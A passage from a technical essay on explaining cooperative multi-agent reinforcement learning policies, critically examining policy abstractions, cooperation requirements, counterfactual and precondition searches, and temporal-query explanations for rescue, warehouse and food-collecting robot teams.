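Here $d_i(x_i, x'_i)$ is the distance between agent $i$'s two states. Any positive $\lambda$ breaks the tie in favour of the single robot. With $\lambda = 2$, moving one robot four cells scores 6, the same as moving two robots one cell each. No user study appears to have tested which values suit people, and I don't expect one value to suit every task.

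Distance is also harder to measure when robots are identical. If two ground robots five cells apart swap places, the total distance between the joint states before and after is 10, although the scene looks the same apart from the robots' labels. A measure that ignored labels would make this distance zero, but it would hide a real difference if the policy has learned to give the two robots fixed roles, because swapping them would then change what the team does.

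### Possible parts, impossible wholes

A joint state can break the rules even if each agent's part of it is fine. In many grid worlds, for example, two robots can't occupy the same cell. If a program places four robots independently on a 25-cell grid, each position is legal by itself, but at least two robots share a cell in 22% of cases.

Shared facts are another source of errors. If each robot's state includes whether the fire is burning, a search that changes one feature at a time will produce joint states in which the fire is out for one robot and burning for the others. In a warehouse, the search might produce a state in which two robots are each carrying the same shelf.

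Tasks that need several robots make this worse. Suppose removing an obstacle takes two robots, and the joint state records which robots have helped. Changing one entry gives an impossible state in which one robot removed the obstacle alone. The nearest legal alternative is two changes away, so a search that stops at the first counterfactual may never reach it.

A program could check each candidate against a list of rules, but someone would have to write rules for each agent and rules that link the agents. GANterfactual-RL produced impossible states on the bike-sharing task, which Gajcin and colleagues attribute to the generator not accounting for causal relations between features. A team has more of these relations than a single agent. Searching through the simulator avoids impossible states, but the search tree is enormous.

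### The few states that a trained team visits

The calculations above count everything a team could do, but a trained team does far less because its policy favours a few good routes. Boggess and colleagues use this to build a policy abstraction, a small model of the team's behaviour.

1. Someone chooses yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has completed a task.
2. The program runs the trained policy and records each joint state, the joint action taken there and the joint state that followed.
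3. It replaces each joint state with the values of the features for every agent. This is the abstract state $s$.
4. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting:

$$\hat{T}(s, \mathbf{a}, s') = \frac{n(s, \mathbf{a}, s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s, \mathbf{a}, s'')} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of times the program saw that transition.

In 2023, the only features were which agents had completed which tasks, so $N$ agents and $G$ tasks give $2^{NG}$ combinations. The table compares this number with the number of abstract states in five of the twelve cases that Boggess and colleagues tested.

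| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Combinations | Abstract states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 3 | 512 | 28 |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 33,554,432 | 445 |
| Collecting food | 5 | 5 | 33,554,432 | 152 |
| Warehouse deliveries | 4 | 8 | about 4.3 billion | 1,089 |
| Doors with pressure plates | 9 | 5 | about 35 trillion | 132 |

The twelve abstractions have between 28 and 1,089 states. More agents don't always mean more states. In the food-collecting game, the number fell from 211 with four agents and four tasks to 152 with five of each. Boggess and colleagues explain that agents can end up taking the same routes more often, so there are fewer states to record. Their 2022 abstractions, which used different features, had between 5 and 839 states, and the one for 19 warehouse robots had only 114.

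This is a good reply to the claim that joint policies are too large to explain at all, but a weaker defence of counterfactual search, for two reasons. Some combinations are missing because the rules forbid them, so the gap between the last two columns overstates how selective the policies are. The abstractions also contain only what occurred during evaluation. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues evaluated each policy for at most 10,000 steps, and the abstraction for nine food-collecting agents had 5,841 different transitions. If each step gave one sample, more than half of the samples added a new transition, and a longer run would probably have found more.

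The more serious limitation is that people often ask about things the team doesn't do. The abstraction for the nine agents with pressure plates has 266 transitions, so it contains at most 266 of the 1,953,125 joint actions that nine agents with five actions each can take. Most of RACCER's failures in GridWorld also occurred on questions about actions that the agent would never take. For a team, almost every fully specified joint action may be one it would never take, which is another reason to ask about a few named agents.

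### What an abstraction loses

An abstraction is small because it merges states. In the 2023 version, all joint states in which no robot has completed a task become one abstract state, wherever the robots are. For three robots on a 25-cell grid, this merges up to 15,625 arrangements. A user therefore can't learn from an explanation built on this model that ground robot 1 would have turned east if it had been two cells further north.

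A merged state also doesn't have a single joint action. The robots may drive in any direction before they complete their first task, and the abstraction treats that whole period as one state, so it records many joint actions for it. The definition of a counterfactual as the nearest state with a different action therefore doesn't apply directly. One could look for the nearest abstract state in which a given joint action ever occurs, or the nearest in which it is the most common, and these might be different states.

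Merging states can even create behaviour that the team never shows. Suppose that in some runs the robots put out the fire, then remove the obstacle, and finish near victim A, whom they rescue next. In other runs they remove the obstacle first, then put out the fire and rescue victim B. If the same robots do the same jobs, both kinds of run pass through one abstract state, in which the fire is out and the obstacle is gone. The abstraction therefore contains a path that starts with the fire and ends with victim B, although no run followed it. Boggess and colleagues describe their 2022 abstraction as sound because every transition is based on at least one sampled decision, but this doesn't guarantee that any run followed a given path from start to finish.

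More features would reduce these losses. The 2022 version kept some information about position by also recording which tasks each robot could detect from a neighbouring cell. The abstraction for three rescue robots then had 63 states, out of 262,144 possible combinations of 18 features. But with four agents, adding one binary feature per agent multiplies the possible combinations by 16, and someone has to know in advance which features the explanation will need. Task completion is a sensible choice for questions about who does what. It records which robots completed a task together, but not where they were.

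## Cooperation requirements and why agents cannot be explained one by one

A record of which robots completed a task together doesn't show whether one of them could have done it alone. That depends on the task's cooperation requirement, a condition that the task succeeds only if certain agents act on it together. One way to write the requirement down is to list the smallest groups that can complete the task. With $U$ for the aerial robot and $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the ground robots, the lists for the rescue grid are

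$$
\begin{aligned}
W(\text{obstacle}) &= \{\{G_1, G_2\}\},\\
W(\text{victim}) &= \{\{U, G_1\},\ \{U, G_2\}\},\\
W(\text{fire}) &= \{\{U\},\ \{G_1\},\ \{G_2\}\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

A task requires cooperation if every group on its list has at least two members. Such a task either requires one fixed group or allows a choice of partner. The obstacle requires both ground robots, written $G_1 \land G_2$. The victim requires the aerial robot and either ground robot, written $U \land (G_1 \lor G_2)$.

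*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) uses a broader definition, under which a problem requires cooperation if the whole team can solve it but no single member can. This includes problems where the agents take turns. For example, getting a parcel to a town in another region may take a plane and then a truck if the town has no airport. By this standard, putting out the fire requires cooperation while the obstacle blocks the way, but one robot can do it alone once the obstacle is cleared.

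The plane and the truck need each other because their abilities differ, so one vehicle that could both fly and drive could do the job alone. Agents with the same abilities can also need each other. Suppose two parcels have to go from one depot to two towns along one-way roads. A truck that drives to one town can't come back for the other parcel, so the job takes two trucks. The obstacle example is harder to classify because its two ground robots have to act at the same moment, and Zhang and Kambhampati analyse only actions that happen one at a time.

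### What separate counterfactuals miss

Suppose a user asks why ground robot 1 isn't removing the obstacle. Under a simple policy, it might act as follows.

| Ground robot 1 beside obstacle | Ground robot 2 beside obstacle | Action of ground robot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | drives |
| no | yes | drives |
| yes | no | waits |
| yes | yes | removes the obstacle |

If ground robot 2 is already in place, moving ground robot 1 beside the obstacle gives a correct counterfactual. If both robots are away, no change to ground robot 1's position will make it remove the obstacle, so a search that varies only that robot's state will find nothing. If the user had instead asked for any action other than the current one, the search would return a state in which the robot waits beside the obstacle, and the user might conclude that sending it there is pointless.

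A method that learns from recorded runs fails in another way. Ground robot 2 was present every time ground robot 1 removed the obstacle, but a description of ground robot 1's own state leaves this out. The explanation would be that ground robot 1 removes the obstacle when the robot is beside it, and ground robot 2 would get the same explanation. Neither would include the condition that the other robot must be there too. Readers couldn't work this out from the two explanations together, because separate explanations of the fire, which any robot can fight alone, would have the same form.

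With interchangeable partners, the problem arises when all of them are present. Suppose all three robots are beside the victim. The aerial robot can carry out the rescue with either ground robot, so the rescue still succeeds if one of them leaves. Changing one ground robot at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, yet the rescue fails if both leave. Wachter and colleagues' caution about unchanged features thus applies to whole robots too.

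A search that can change several robots at once would handle all these cases, but it would have many more options to consider. A team of 19 has 19 single robots to vary, 171 pairs, and 524,287 groups of any size.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) compares two ways to explain agents that each have their own policy. One explains each agent separately and then merges the answers, and the other tracks the whole team. For nine rescue robots with seven tasks, the merged answer to a question about when certain robots do a task contained 54 conditions, while the team method's answer contained 11. In a study with 21 people, participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the team method. However, that method also marked some conditions as uncertain, and at least one question offered "maybe" as an answer, so the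 improvement may not be due only to how the method handles cooperation.

In another study, 20 people answered questions about summaries of the team's behaviour. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with summaries of the whole team and 3.1 with separate summaries of each agent shown side by side. Boggess and colleagues point out that each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely behaviour. For example, suppose any two of three robots can remove an obstacle, and each pair does so in a third of the runs. Each robot takes part in two thirds of the runs, so its most likely sequence includes removing the obstacle. Side by side, the three sequences show all three robots removing it, although only two ever do so in the same run.

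### When one agent is enough

Explaining agents one at a time still has advantages. The search takes little computation, the answers are short, and they can be fully accurate for a task that one agent does alone. If a robot is putting out a nearby fire by itself, a list of its teammates' positions would only distract the user.

Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s state and $x_{-i}$ the states of all the others. A separate explanation is safe if

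$$\pi_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = \pi_i(x_i, x'_{-i})$$

for every alternative $x'_{-i}$ that could arise in the situations the user is asking about. Moving a teammate then never changes what agent $i$ does, so there is no reason to mention the teammate. A task that one agent can do alone doesn't always meet this condition. A robot may leave the fire to a teammate that is closer, and then the teammate's position belongs in the explanation.

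*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) gives some evidence on how often teammates matter, using Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. It builds a graph of one trained cook's states and actions from 1,500 recorded games per kitchen, then creates a copy of the cook that chooses its actions from the graph. If the copy scores about as well as the original, the graph probably contains most of the information the cook's decisions depend on.

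In most of the five kitchens, the copy didn't need information about its partner. The exception was a kitchen where a divide separated the supplies, so neither cook could make soup alone. There, the copy did well only if the graph included the partner's location. Including it also improved some copies' scores in other kitchens, so a partner can matter even when cooperation is optional. The test is also indirect, because a copy can score well without behaving exactly like the original. In two kitchens, copies that always took the most frequent action scored higher than the original.

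A user can still ask about one cook in the divided kitchen without needing a joint explanation of everything both cooks do, as long as the description of the situation includes the other cook.

Accurate explanations of each agent may also fail to account for a mistake by the team. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one that occurs because the agents' actions are incompatible, even though each agent takes the action it estimates to be best. They look for likely failures by comparing the agents' estimates of future reward. If two agents share a reward but one expects a return of 100 and the other 20, at least one estimate must be wrong. In most of the set-ups they tested, starting runs from states where the estimates disagreed exposed more low-reward runs than random or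 genetic search did. But they acknowledge that they can't tell from a low reward alone whether poor coordination caused it.

### Sorting states and shortening the description

The method Boggess and colleagues published in 2022 includes the rest of the team by working on an abstraction of the joint policy. For a question of the form "When do these agents do these actions?", it works as follows.

1. Build the policy abstraction. With three rescue robots, each joint state has 18 yes-or-no features, six per robot.
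2. Go through the abstract states and look at every joint action that the team took in each. If at least one of them contains the queried actions, put the state in the target set. Otherwise, put it in the non-target set.
3. Write each state as a row of ones and zeros.
4. Find a short logical formula that is true in every target state and false in every non-target state.
5. Turn the formula into a sentence with a template.

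The fourth step uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas. Suppose that the only features are whether the aerial robot, ground robot 1 and ground robot 2 detect the victim, in that order, and that the team performs the rescue in states 110, 101 and 111. The algorithm merges rows that differ in a single place:

- 110 and 111 become 11–, because the last feature makes no difference.
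- 101 and 111 become 1–1, because the middle feature makes no difference.

When no more merging is possible, it keeps the fewest rows that together cover all the targets. Here it needs both, which gives

$$(u \land g_1) \lor (u \land g_2),$$

where $u$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ mean that the corresponding robot detects the victim. The aerial robot needs one partner, and either will do. For the obstacle, with one feature per ground robot, the only target is 11. There is nothing to merge it with, so the formula requires both robots.

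Real abstractions are much harder to simplify. Each term in a formula can require a feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so 18 features allow $3^{18}$, or about 387 million, possible terms. Nearly all the possible combinations of these features are missing from the recorded runs, and the algorithm can treat those as true or false, whichever makes the formula shorter. A feature that has nothing to do with the rescue can therefore enter the explanation if it happened to separate the two sets of states.

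### When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?

This is what happened when Boggess and colleagues asked when the aerial robot rescues the victim. Without filters, the answer was that it does so when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the obstacle. If $f$ and $o$ mean that ground robot 1 detects the fire and the obstacle, this simplifies to

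$$(u \land \lnot f) \lor (u \land \lnot o) = u \land \lnot(f \land o).$$

According to this answer, the aerial robot rescues the victim whenever it detects the victim, unless ground robot 1 is next to both the fire and the obstacle. The answer leaves out that the aerial robot needs a partner.

To prevent this, the full method first applies three filters, based on what somebody already knows about the task:

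- *Relevant agents.* Here these are all three robots, since either ground robot can be the partner.
- *Relevant features.* Only detecting the victim and completing the rescue count, and the program ignores the fire and the obstacle.
- *Relevant action sets.* The joint action must include a rescue by the aerial robot and ground robot 1, or by the aerial robot and ground robot 2.

This leaves six features and at most 729 terms. The filtered answer is that the aerial robot rescues the victim when it and at least one of ground robots 1 and 2 detect the victim.

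The filter on action sets also restricts which states count as targets. Without it, the program checks only that the aerial robot is attempting a rescue, so a state in which it tries alone would count. The filter requires at least one ground robot to be attempting the rescue at the same time.

Filtering may remove a feature that affected the team's choice. Suppose the aerial robot and ground robot 1 are both beside the victim, but ground robot 1 is also beside the obstacle and the team always removes the obstacle first. Without the obstacle features, this state would look the same as one in which the rescue goes ahead, and no formula could separate them. The answer also doesn't show how often the team performs the rescue in the states it describes, because one recorded rescue is enough to make a state a target.

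### Why not, and what instead

To explain why robots don't do something in a state, the program compares that state with all the states in which they do it. The formula then describes what is true of that state and of none of the others. Boggess and colleagues asked why the two ground robots don't remove the obstacle in a state where neither is near it. The unfiltered answer was that ground robot 1 doesn't detect the obstacle, and the filtered answer was that neither robot does.

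Like the precondition search, the unfiltered version gives only one of the two missing conditions, because it searches for a short formula. If both robots detect the obstacle whenever they remove it, one missing condition is enough to distinguish the real state from every successful one. The same would be true after filtering, so the filters alone don't explain why the second answer includes both robots. Some other detail of the minimisation probably does.

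The third type of question is about what an agent does under certain conditions, and it can be answered by counting alone. For the aerial robot when it detects the victim, the unfiltered answer is that it can rescue the victim, move or wait. The filtered answer, that it is most likely to rescue the victim, is shorter but leaves out the waiting. If the robot waits because no partner has arrived, somebody who doesn't know about the cooperation requirement would need to be told about the waiting.

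### Speed

Boggess and colleagues ran both versions on a laptop and stopped any query that took longer than an hour. The table shows some of the times for "when" questions.

| Environment | Agents | Abstract states | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | over 1 hour | 0.03 s |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | over 1 hour | 0.07 s |
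| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | over 1 hour | 3.9 s |
| Collecting food | 4 | 15 | 3.6 s | 0.001 s |
| Collecting food | 9 | 482 | over 1 hour | 0.2 s |

The unfiltered version therefore becomes impractical with as few as four agents. This is due to the number of features as well as the number of abstract states. Each extra agent adds its own copy of every feature, and the algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the total number of features. Four warehouse robots have only 16 abstract states, but their query took about 46 times as long as the one for three rescue robots, which have 63.

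The filters help most when only a few agents are relevant to the task. If the aerial robot could choose its partner from 18 ground robots, all 19 robots would be relevant and the answer would need 18 alternatives. If any two of 19 identical robots could do a job, it would need 171 alternatives. The phrase "any two robots" would be much easier to read, but the formula has to name each pair. Even with filters, the answer for five rescue robots had ten clauses.

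### The study with 116 people

Boggess and colleagues then asked 116 people to answer 12 questions about search and rescue, six with filtered explanations and six with unfiltered ones. In a typical question, participants saw a map and an explanation of when a robot rescues a victim, and had to decide whether the robot would rescue the victim on that map. They averaged 5.2 correct answers out of 6 with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered explanations significantly higher on all seven measures, including satisfaction and trust.

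A score of 2.3 is about what guessing would produce. In the sample questions that Boggess and colleagues published, "when" and "why not" questions had two possible answers and "what" questions had six. If all the questions followed this pattern, someone who guessed every time would average 2.33. The unfiltered explanations may therefore not have helped at all, but the study had no group without explanations to confirm this.

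The statistical test appears to have treated the 1,392 answers as independent, although each person gave 12 of them. This overstates the certainty of the result, but the difference is so large that a stricter test would probably still find it. The study's finding is fairly narrow. Participants could answer the sample questions about when a robot acts by comparing the map with the conditions in the explanation, so they were bound to do badly with an explanation that left out the partner. They didn't have to direct the robots or find a fault in the policy.

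The same people also answered questions about two summaries of the team's most probable run: a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each completed task, and an animation. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. One sample question asked which robots are required to remove an obstacle. A chart of a single run can suggest the right answer if only one group can do the job, but it can mislead when partners are interchangeable. In the chart for the three-robot example, the aerial robot and ground robot 2 rescue the victim. A reader could easily conclude that ground robot 2 is required, although ground robot 1 would do as well.

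### Who supplies the requirements

One objection to the filters' strong results is that the method does not discover the cooperation requirements it reports. The explanation can include the aerial robot's need for a ground robot because somebody put this fact into the filters beforehand.

Mistakes in the filters would therefore be hard to notice. If somebody listed ground robot 1 as a possible partner but forgot ground robot 2, the program would put states in which only ground robot 2 helps into the non-target set, and the explanation would present ground robot 1 as indispensable. If somebody wrongly believed that fighting a fire takes two robots, the program would ignore every fire that one robot put out alone. If the team had ever fought a fire in pairs, the explanation would describe only those cases and seem to confirm the mistake.

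The objection matters less when the rules are well known. A warehouse engineer usually knows which loads take two robots but may not know when a trained policy will bring those robots together, which the method can still show. The objection matters more for an operator who doesn't know the rules, and who is also the person most likely to ask why a robot is waiting. Boggess and colleagues' 2025 method still relies on domain knowledge to choose the relevant features, whereas their 2023 method infers from sampled states that one robot needs another's help. Their example is a victim whom two robots must rescue together.

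A program could in principle work out the requirements from the environment's rules. Zhang and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a solvable problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as planning in general. Their proof takes any planning problem for one agent and adds a helper that can reach the goal in a single action once the first agent has done something easy to enable it. The two can always succeed together, so cooperation is required only if the first agent can't solve the original problem alone. A fast test for required cooperation would therefore also be a fast test for whether the original problem has a solution.

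Zhang and Kambhampati look instead for conditions that are quick to check, such as differences in the agents' abilities. But these checks require written rules, and often only a simulator is available for a trained team. In that case, one could run each task with fewer robots to see whether it still succeeds. Watching the trained team is not enough, because if it always sends two robots to a fire, the record is the same whether or not the fire needs both.

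## Why a team does not follow another plan

Someone who knows which tasks need several robots may still want the team to do them in a different order or with different partners. An operator might see that a rescue team fights a fire first and ask why two of the robots don't clear an obstacle before that. For a single agent, Sreedharan and colleagues answer such questions with their precondition search, which tries the failed action in many states and rules out every concept the action doesn't need. In 2023, Boggess and colleagues extended this search to teams as a baseline for their own method, which works quite differently.

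### The search with joint states and joint actions

The definitions change only slightly, with joint states and joint actions replacing single ones. A concept explains why the user's plan fails if the first joint action that fails requires that concept and the joint state at that point lacks it.

Planning researchers have long treated joint actions this way. According to *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011), a joint action whose parts are compatible is equivalent to a single agent's action with the preconditions of all the parts.

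Boggess and colleagues also changed how the search collects samples. The original search takes random walks through the environment, while the extended search samples only what the trained policy does. They describe the extension in one paragraph, without giving the sampling budget or the list of concepts, and the instructions for their published code, *Explainable MARL For Temporal Queries*, don't mention it. Boggess and colleagues warn that the extended search can miss cooperation requirements, but don't analyse why. The analysis below follows from the definition of the search. Nobody has tested it in an experiment, and the numbers are only illustrations.

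One difficulty is that a joint action specifies what every agent does. Suppose the user wants the aerial robot to rescue the victim alone while the ground robots drive elsewhere. The program tries this joint action in one state after another, and it fails every time because no ground robot helps. Without a success, the program can't rule anything out. The rescue needs a teammate's action at the same step, which is not a fact about the state.

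In *Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects* (2019), preconditions can refer to other agents' actions. In one of its small examples, an action works alongside one action of a teammate and fails alongside another. Adding a concept such as "a ground robot is helping" to the user's list would not be enough, because the search never varies the joint action and the concept would be false in every trial. The program would also have to try the aerial robot's action together with different actions by the others.

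### Two robots in place at the same time

Even with the right joint action, successes may be too rare. Suppose both ground robots try to remove the obstacle, and each of them is beside it in 10% of the sampled states. If their positions are independent, both are in place in 1% of the states, and the probability that 100 samples contain no such state is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

For a task that needs only one robot, the same calculation gives $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 samples with one robot, 299 with two and 2,995 with three.

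If the search has no example of the action succeeding, its basic version can return any concept that was false when the action failed. The operator might be told that the robots couldn't remove the obstacle because the victim wasn't safe yet. The probabilistic version leaves every candidate concept at its starting probability. Sreedharan and colleagues intend the program to withhold explanations below a chosen level of confidence, so the operator would get no explanation rather than a wrong one.

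One success usually isn't enough to rule out every irrelevant candidate either. If ten irrelevant candidates are each true half the time, the program needs eight successes for a 95% chance of ruling out all ten. That takes about 80 samples on average with one robot and 800 with two, which is more than the 500-sample budget for Montezuma's Revenge.

Sampling from the policy can help, because a trained team doesn't move its robots independently. If the two ground robots always arrive at the obstacle together, both are in place in 10% of the samples, instead of the 1% expected if they moved independently. But users often ask about something the team avoids doing. If the policy never brings those two robots together, more samples won't help, whereas a random walk would have a small chance of doing so.

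### When either partner would do

The victim needs the aerial robot and one ground robot, no matter which. Suppose all three robots attempt the rescue, and an attempt from elsewhere on the grid has no effect. It fails because only the aerial robot is beside the victim. The program now has two candidates, "ground robot 1 is beside the victim" and "ground robot 2 is beside the victim". The aerial robot is in place in all three of these samples:

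| Sample | Ground robot 1 beside victim | Ground robot 2 beside victim | Rescue | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | fails | both |
| 2 | yes | no | works | ground robot 1 |
| 3 | no | yes | works | none |

The program rules out both concepts after one success with each partner. It then reports that the vocabulary is incomplete, although the user has supplied a concept for every relevant fact. Using probabilities doesn't prevent this. If each concept is true in 10% of states and its classifier misses it 0.3% of the time, a single rescue without ground robot 2 lowers the probability of that robot's concept from 0.5 to about 0.003. The program drops concepts below 0.01, so it still rules this one out.

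The appendix to Sreedharan and colleagues' paper gives a fix. Any logical precondition can be rewritten as a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause is an "or" of simple concepts or their negations. The program can then treat each clause as a new concept. In this example, the clause is "at least one ground robot is beside the victim". It is false in the failed state and true in samples 2 and 3, so the program keeps it and gives the right explanation.

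The search can therefore handle interchangeable partners in principle. In their experiments, however, Sreedharan and colleagues added only negations, and adding "or" clauses makes the list of candidates much longer. A clause can explain the failure only if every part of it is false in the failed state. With the 18 features that described the three rescue robots in 2022, this rule still leaves 262,143 clauses, including 18 single concepts and 153 pairs.

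Some of these clauses are true whenever the rescue works but are too weak to be useful. For example, no sample could rule out "a ground robot is beside the victim, or the fire is out". The confidence formula does favour the better clause, because it is true less often. If the better clause holds in 19% of all states and the weaker one in 60%, three successful rescues raise their probabilities from 0.5 to 0.99 and 0.82, respectively.

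### A habit that looks like a requirement

Suppose the policy always sends ground robot 1 to the victim, although ground robot 2 would do as well. In every sampled rescue, ground robot 1 is beside the victim and ground robot 2 is not, so the program rules out ground robot 2 as a requirement and keeps ground robot 1. If ground robot 1 is beside the victim in 10% of all sampled states, three rescues raise the probability that it is required from 0.5 to 0.999. An operator whose ground robot 1 has broken down might then call off a rescue that ground robot 2 could have carried out.

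More samples from the same policy can't correct this if the habit has no exceptions. If the team uses ground robot 2 in 5% of its rescues, the program must sample 59 rescues for a 95% chance of including at least one with that robot. Random walks would sometimes bring robot 2 to the victim by accident. Sampling only from the policy therefore produces more examples of cooperation than random walks do, but less variety in who cooperates.

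The same ambiguity arises whenever a program learns preconditions only from successes. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) uses recorded plans that worked to derive bounds on what each action might require, and then makes only plans that are certain to succeed. It may therefore find no plan where one exists. This caution is reasonable for a planner that must not fail, but an explanation is wrong if it presents every possible requirement as a real one.

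An experiment would settle this by placing ground robot 2 beside the victim, keeping ground robot 1 away, and checking whether the rescue works. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) proves that a method based on similar interventions learns no spurious preconditions. For a team, the program would need a simulator that can start from an arrangement the policy never produces.

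If someone instead asks why this team never sends ground robot 2, "it always sends ground robot 1" is a true and relevant answer. But it would be a mistake to present this habit as something the rescue requires.

### Asking about the order of tasks

In Boggess and colleagues' own method, users don't have to specify joint states or joint actions. They list some tasks in order and name the robots for each. For example, a user might ask why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first and leave the fire to robot II afterwards. This is a temporal query, written

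$$\rho = \langle \tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots \rangle,$$

where each $\tau$ is a task together with the exact group that completes it. The team may do any unmentioned tasks whenever it likes. A query is feasible if at least one run of the policy matches it.

The program turns the query into a formula in PCTL*, a logic for describing how systems with random behaviour develop over time:

$$\varphi = \mathsf{P}_{>0}\bigl[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond \cdots))\bigr].$$

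The diamond means "eventually", and $\mathsf{P}_{>0}$ means "with a probability above zero". In the example, the formula is true if there is some chance that robots I and II eventually remove the obstacle and that robot II then eventually fights the fire alone.

A program called PRISM checks this formula against the policy abstraction, in which each state records which robots have completed which tasks. It uses probabilistic model checking, a technique that Saulières thinks explainable reinforcement learning could use more. PRISM searches the whole abstraction for a path that satisfies the formula. If there is one, the answer is that the team can follow the plan.

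This answer can be wrong, although Boggess and colleagues offer a proof that it is always right. They argue that some run of the policy must follow the whole path because each transition in the abstraction comes from at least one sampled decision. But an abstraction that merges states can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, so there may be no single run that follows the whole path. A program could guard against this mistake by running the policy until it produces a run that matches the query.

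### Guided rollouts

If there is no matching path, the team may be unable to follow the plan, or the runs collected so far may not include one in which it does. The program therefore collects more runs before it answers. To decide where to start them, it gives each point along a path a value $U$, the number of query steps the team has completed in the right order. A path that violates the query gets $-\infty$, and the program stops following it.

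For the query "robots II and III fight the fire, then robot II removes the obstacle alone", $U = 0$ at the start. After robots II and III put out the fire, $U = 1$. If robots I and II then remove the obstacle together, $U = -\infty$, because in the query, robot II removes it alone.

The program then proceeds as follows.

1. It sorts the points by $U$, highest first. Where several have the same value, it puts those with the fewest samples first.
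2. It takes the first point on the list and randomly picks one of the recorded joint states that belong to it.
3. It runs the policy from there for a limited number of steps and adds what happens to the abstraction.
4. It repeats this with the next point until it has used up its allowance of runs.
5. It checks the formula again.

The search thus focuses on situations where the team has already followed most of the user's plan. In the example, it would start with those where the fire is out but the obstacle is still there. The policy still chooses every action, however, so the program can find only what the team would do anyway.

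### Repairing the plan

If the formula still fails, the program looks for the reason, changes the plan to remove the problem and tries again. Boggess and colleagues illustrate this with three robots in a different scenario from their 2022 example. In the team's own plan, robots II and III fight the fire, robots I and II remove the obstacle, and robots I and III rescue the victim. The user proposes a plan in which robots I and II remove the obstacle first, robot I then rescues the victim alone, and robots II and III fight the fire last.

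| Round | Plan | Highest $U$ | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacle (I, II), victim (I), fire (II, III) | 0 | The fire must come before the obstacle |
| 2 | Fire (II, III), obstacle (I, II), victim (I) | 2 | Robot I needs robot III's help with the victim |
| 3 | Fire (II, III), obstacle (I, II), victim (I, III) | 3 | None, because the plan is feasible |

In the first round, no path completes even the first step, so the obstacle is the failed task. The program collects the abstract states in which any group has just removed the obstacle and looks for a logical formula that distinguishes them from other states. Let $f$, $o$ and $v$ stand for completing the fire, obstacle and victim tasks. The result is

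$$f_{II} \wedge f_{III} \wedge o_{I} \wedge o_{II}.$$

Robot II appears in both tasks, and a robot can complete only one task per step, so the team must have put out the fire earlier. The program reports this and moves the fire to the front of the plan. In the second round, the first two steps work but the rescue fails. The formula is now $v_I \wedge v_{III}$, so the program reports that robot I needs robot III and adds robot III to the rescue. The third plan matches a path in the abstraction, so the program stops.

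When a formula has several alternative terms, the program uses the one closest to the user's plan, for example one that involves the same robots. If the team did not complete the task in any sample, the program reports the failure without giving a reason, drops the task and continues.

The formulas in the example are shorter than the written method implies. Boggess and colleagues describe comparing the target states with all other possible states, including unsampled ones. Three robots and three tasks give nine features and 512 combinations. If only one combination were a target, separating it from the other 511 would take all nine features, but the formulas use four and two. The lecture slides *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, 2023) describe a narrower comparison, with only the non-target state that has the highest $U$. This fits the example. In the first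 round, that state is the start, which differs from the target in four features. In the second, it is the state just after the obstacle is removed, which differs in two.

The narrower comparison makes the answer readable, but it includes everything that happened between the two states, whether or not it was necessary. If the team fights the fire first only because the fire is closer, the formula is the same, and the user still reads that the fire "must" come first. Nor can the user tell whether robot III is the only possible partner for the rescue or just the usual one. The new method can therefore present a habit as a requirement, as the extended search can.

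The 2025 method by Boggess and colleagues distinguishes conditions that must hold from conditions that may hold. A task is marked "may" when its order relative to the task in question is unclear from the records. If a partner always helps, even just out of habit, that help would still be marked "must".

### How complete the explanations are

Boggess and colleagues call an explanation complete if it gives the reasons for all the failures in a query, and they offer a proof that theirs are. The proof mainly shows that the procedure ends. A query has a finite number of failures, and each round either fixes one or removes the task. But the program identifies failures from the abstraction, so its explanations are complete only with respect to what it has sampled.

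They claim only "with high probability" that a plan is infeasible, provided that the extra runs are numerous and long enough. In the experiments, the program made ten extra runs of at most 50 steps each. Suppose the team would follow the user's plan in 5% of runs from a suitable starting point. The probability that the plan would appear in none of the ten runs is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, and the program would then explain why the team can't do something that it sometimes does. For a 95% chance of seeing the plan at least once, the team would have to follow it in about 26% of runs.

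The definition of feasibility also has a problem. Boggess and colleagues trained their teams with an actor-critic method, and policies of this type usually give every action at least a tiny probability. If theirs do, the team has some chance of following any plan that the environment allows in the available time, so all such plans are feasible by the strict definition. When the program reports that the robots "cannot" do something, this means only that it has no record of them doing it.

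An operator would probably find it more useful to know whether the team follows the plan at least some fraction of the time, such as one time in twenty. The logic allows such thresholds, but the program would need good estimates of how likely whole plans are. An abstraction that merges different situations may not provide those estimates.

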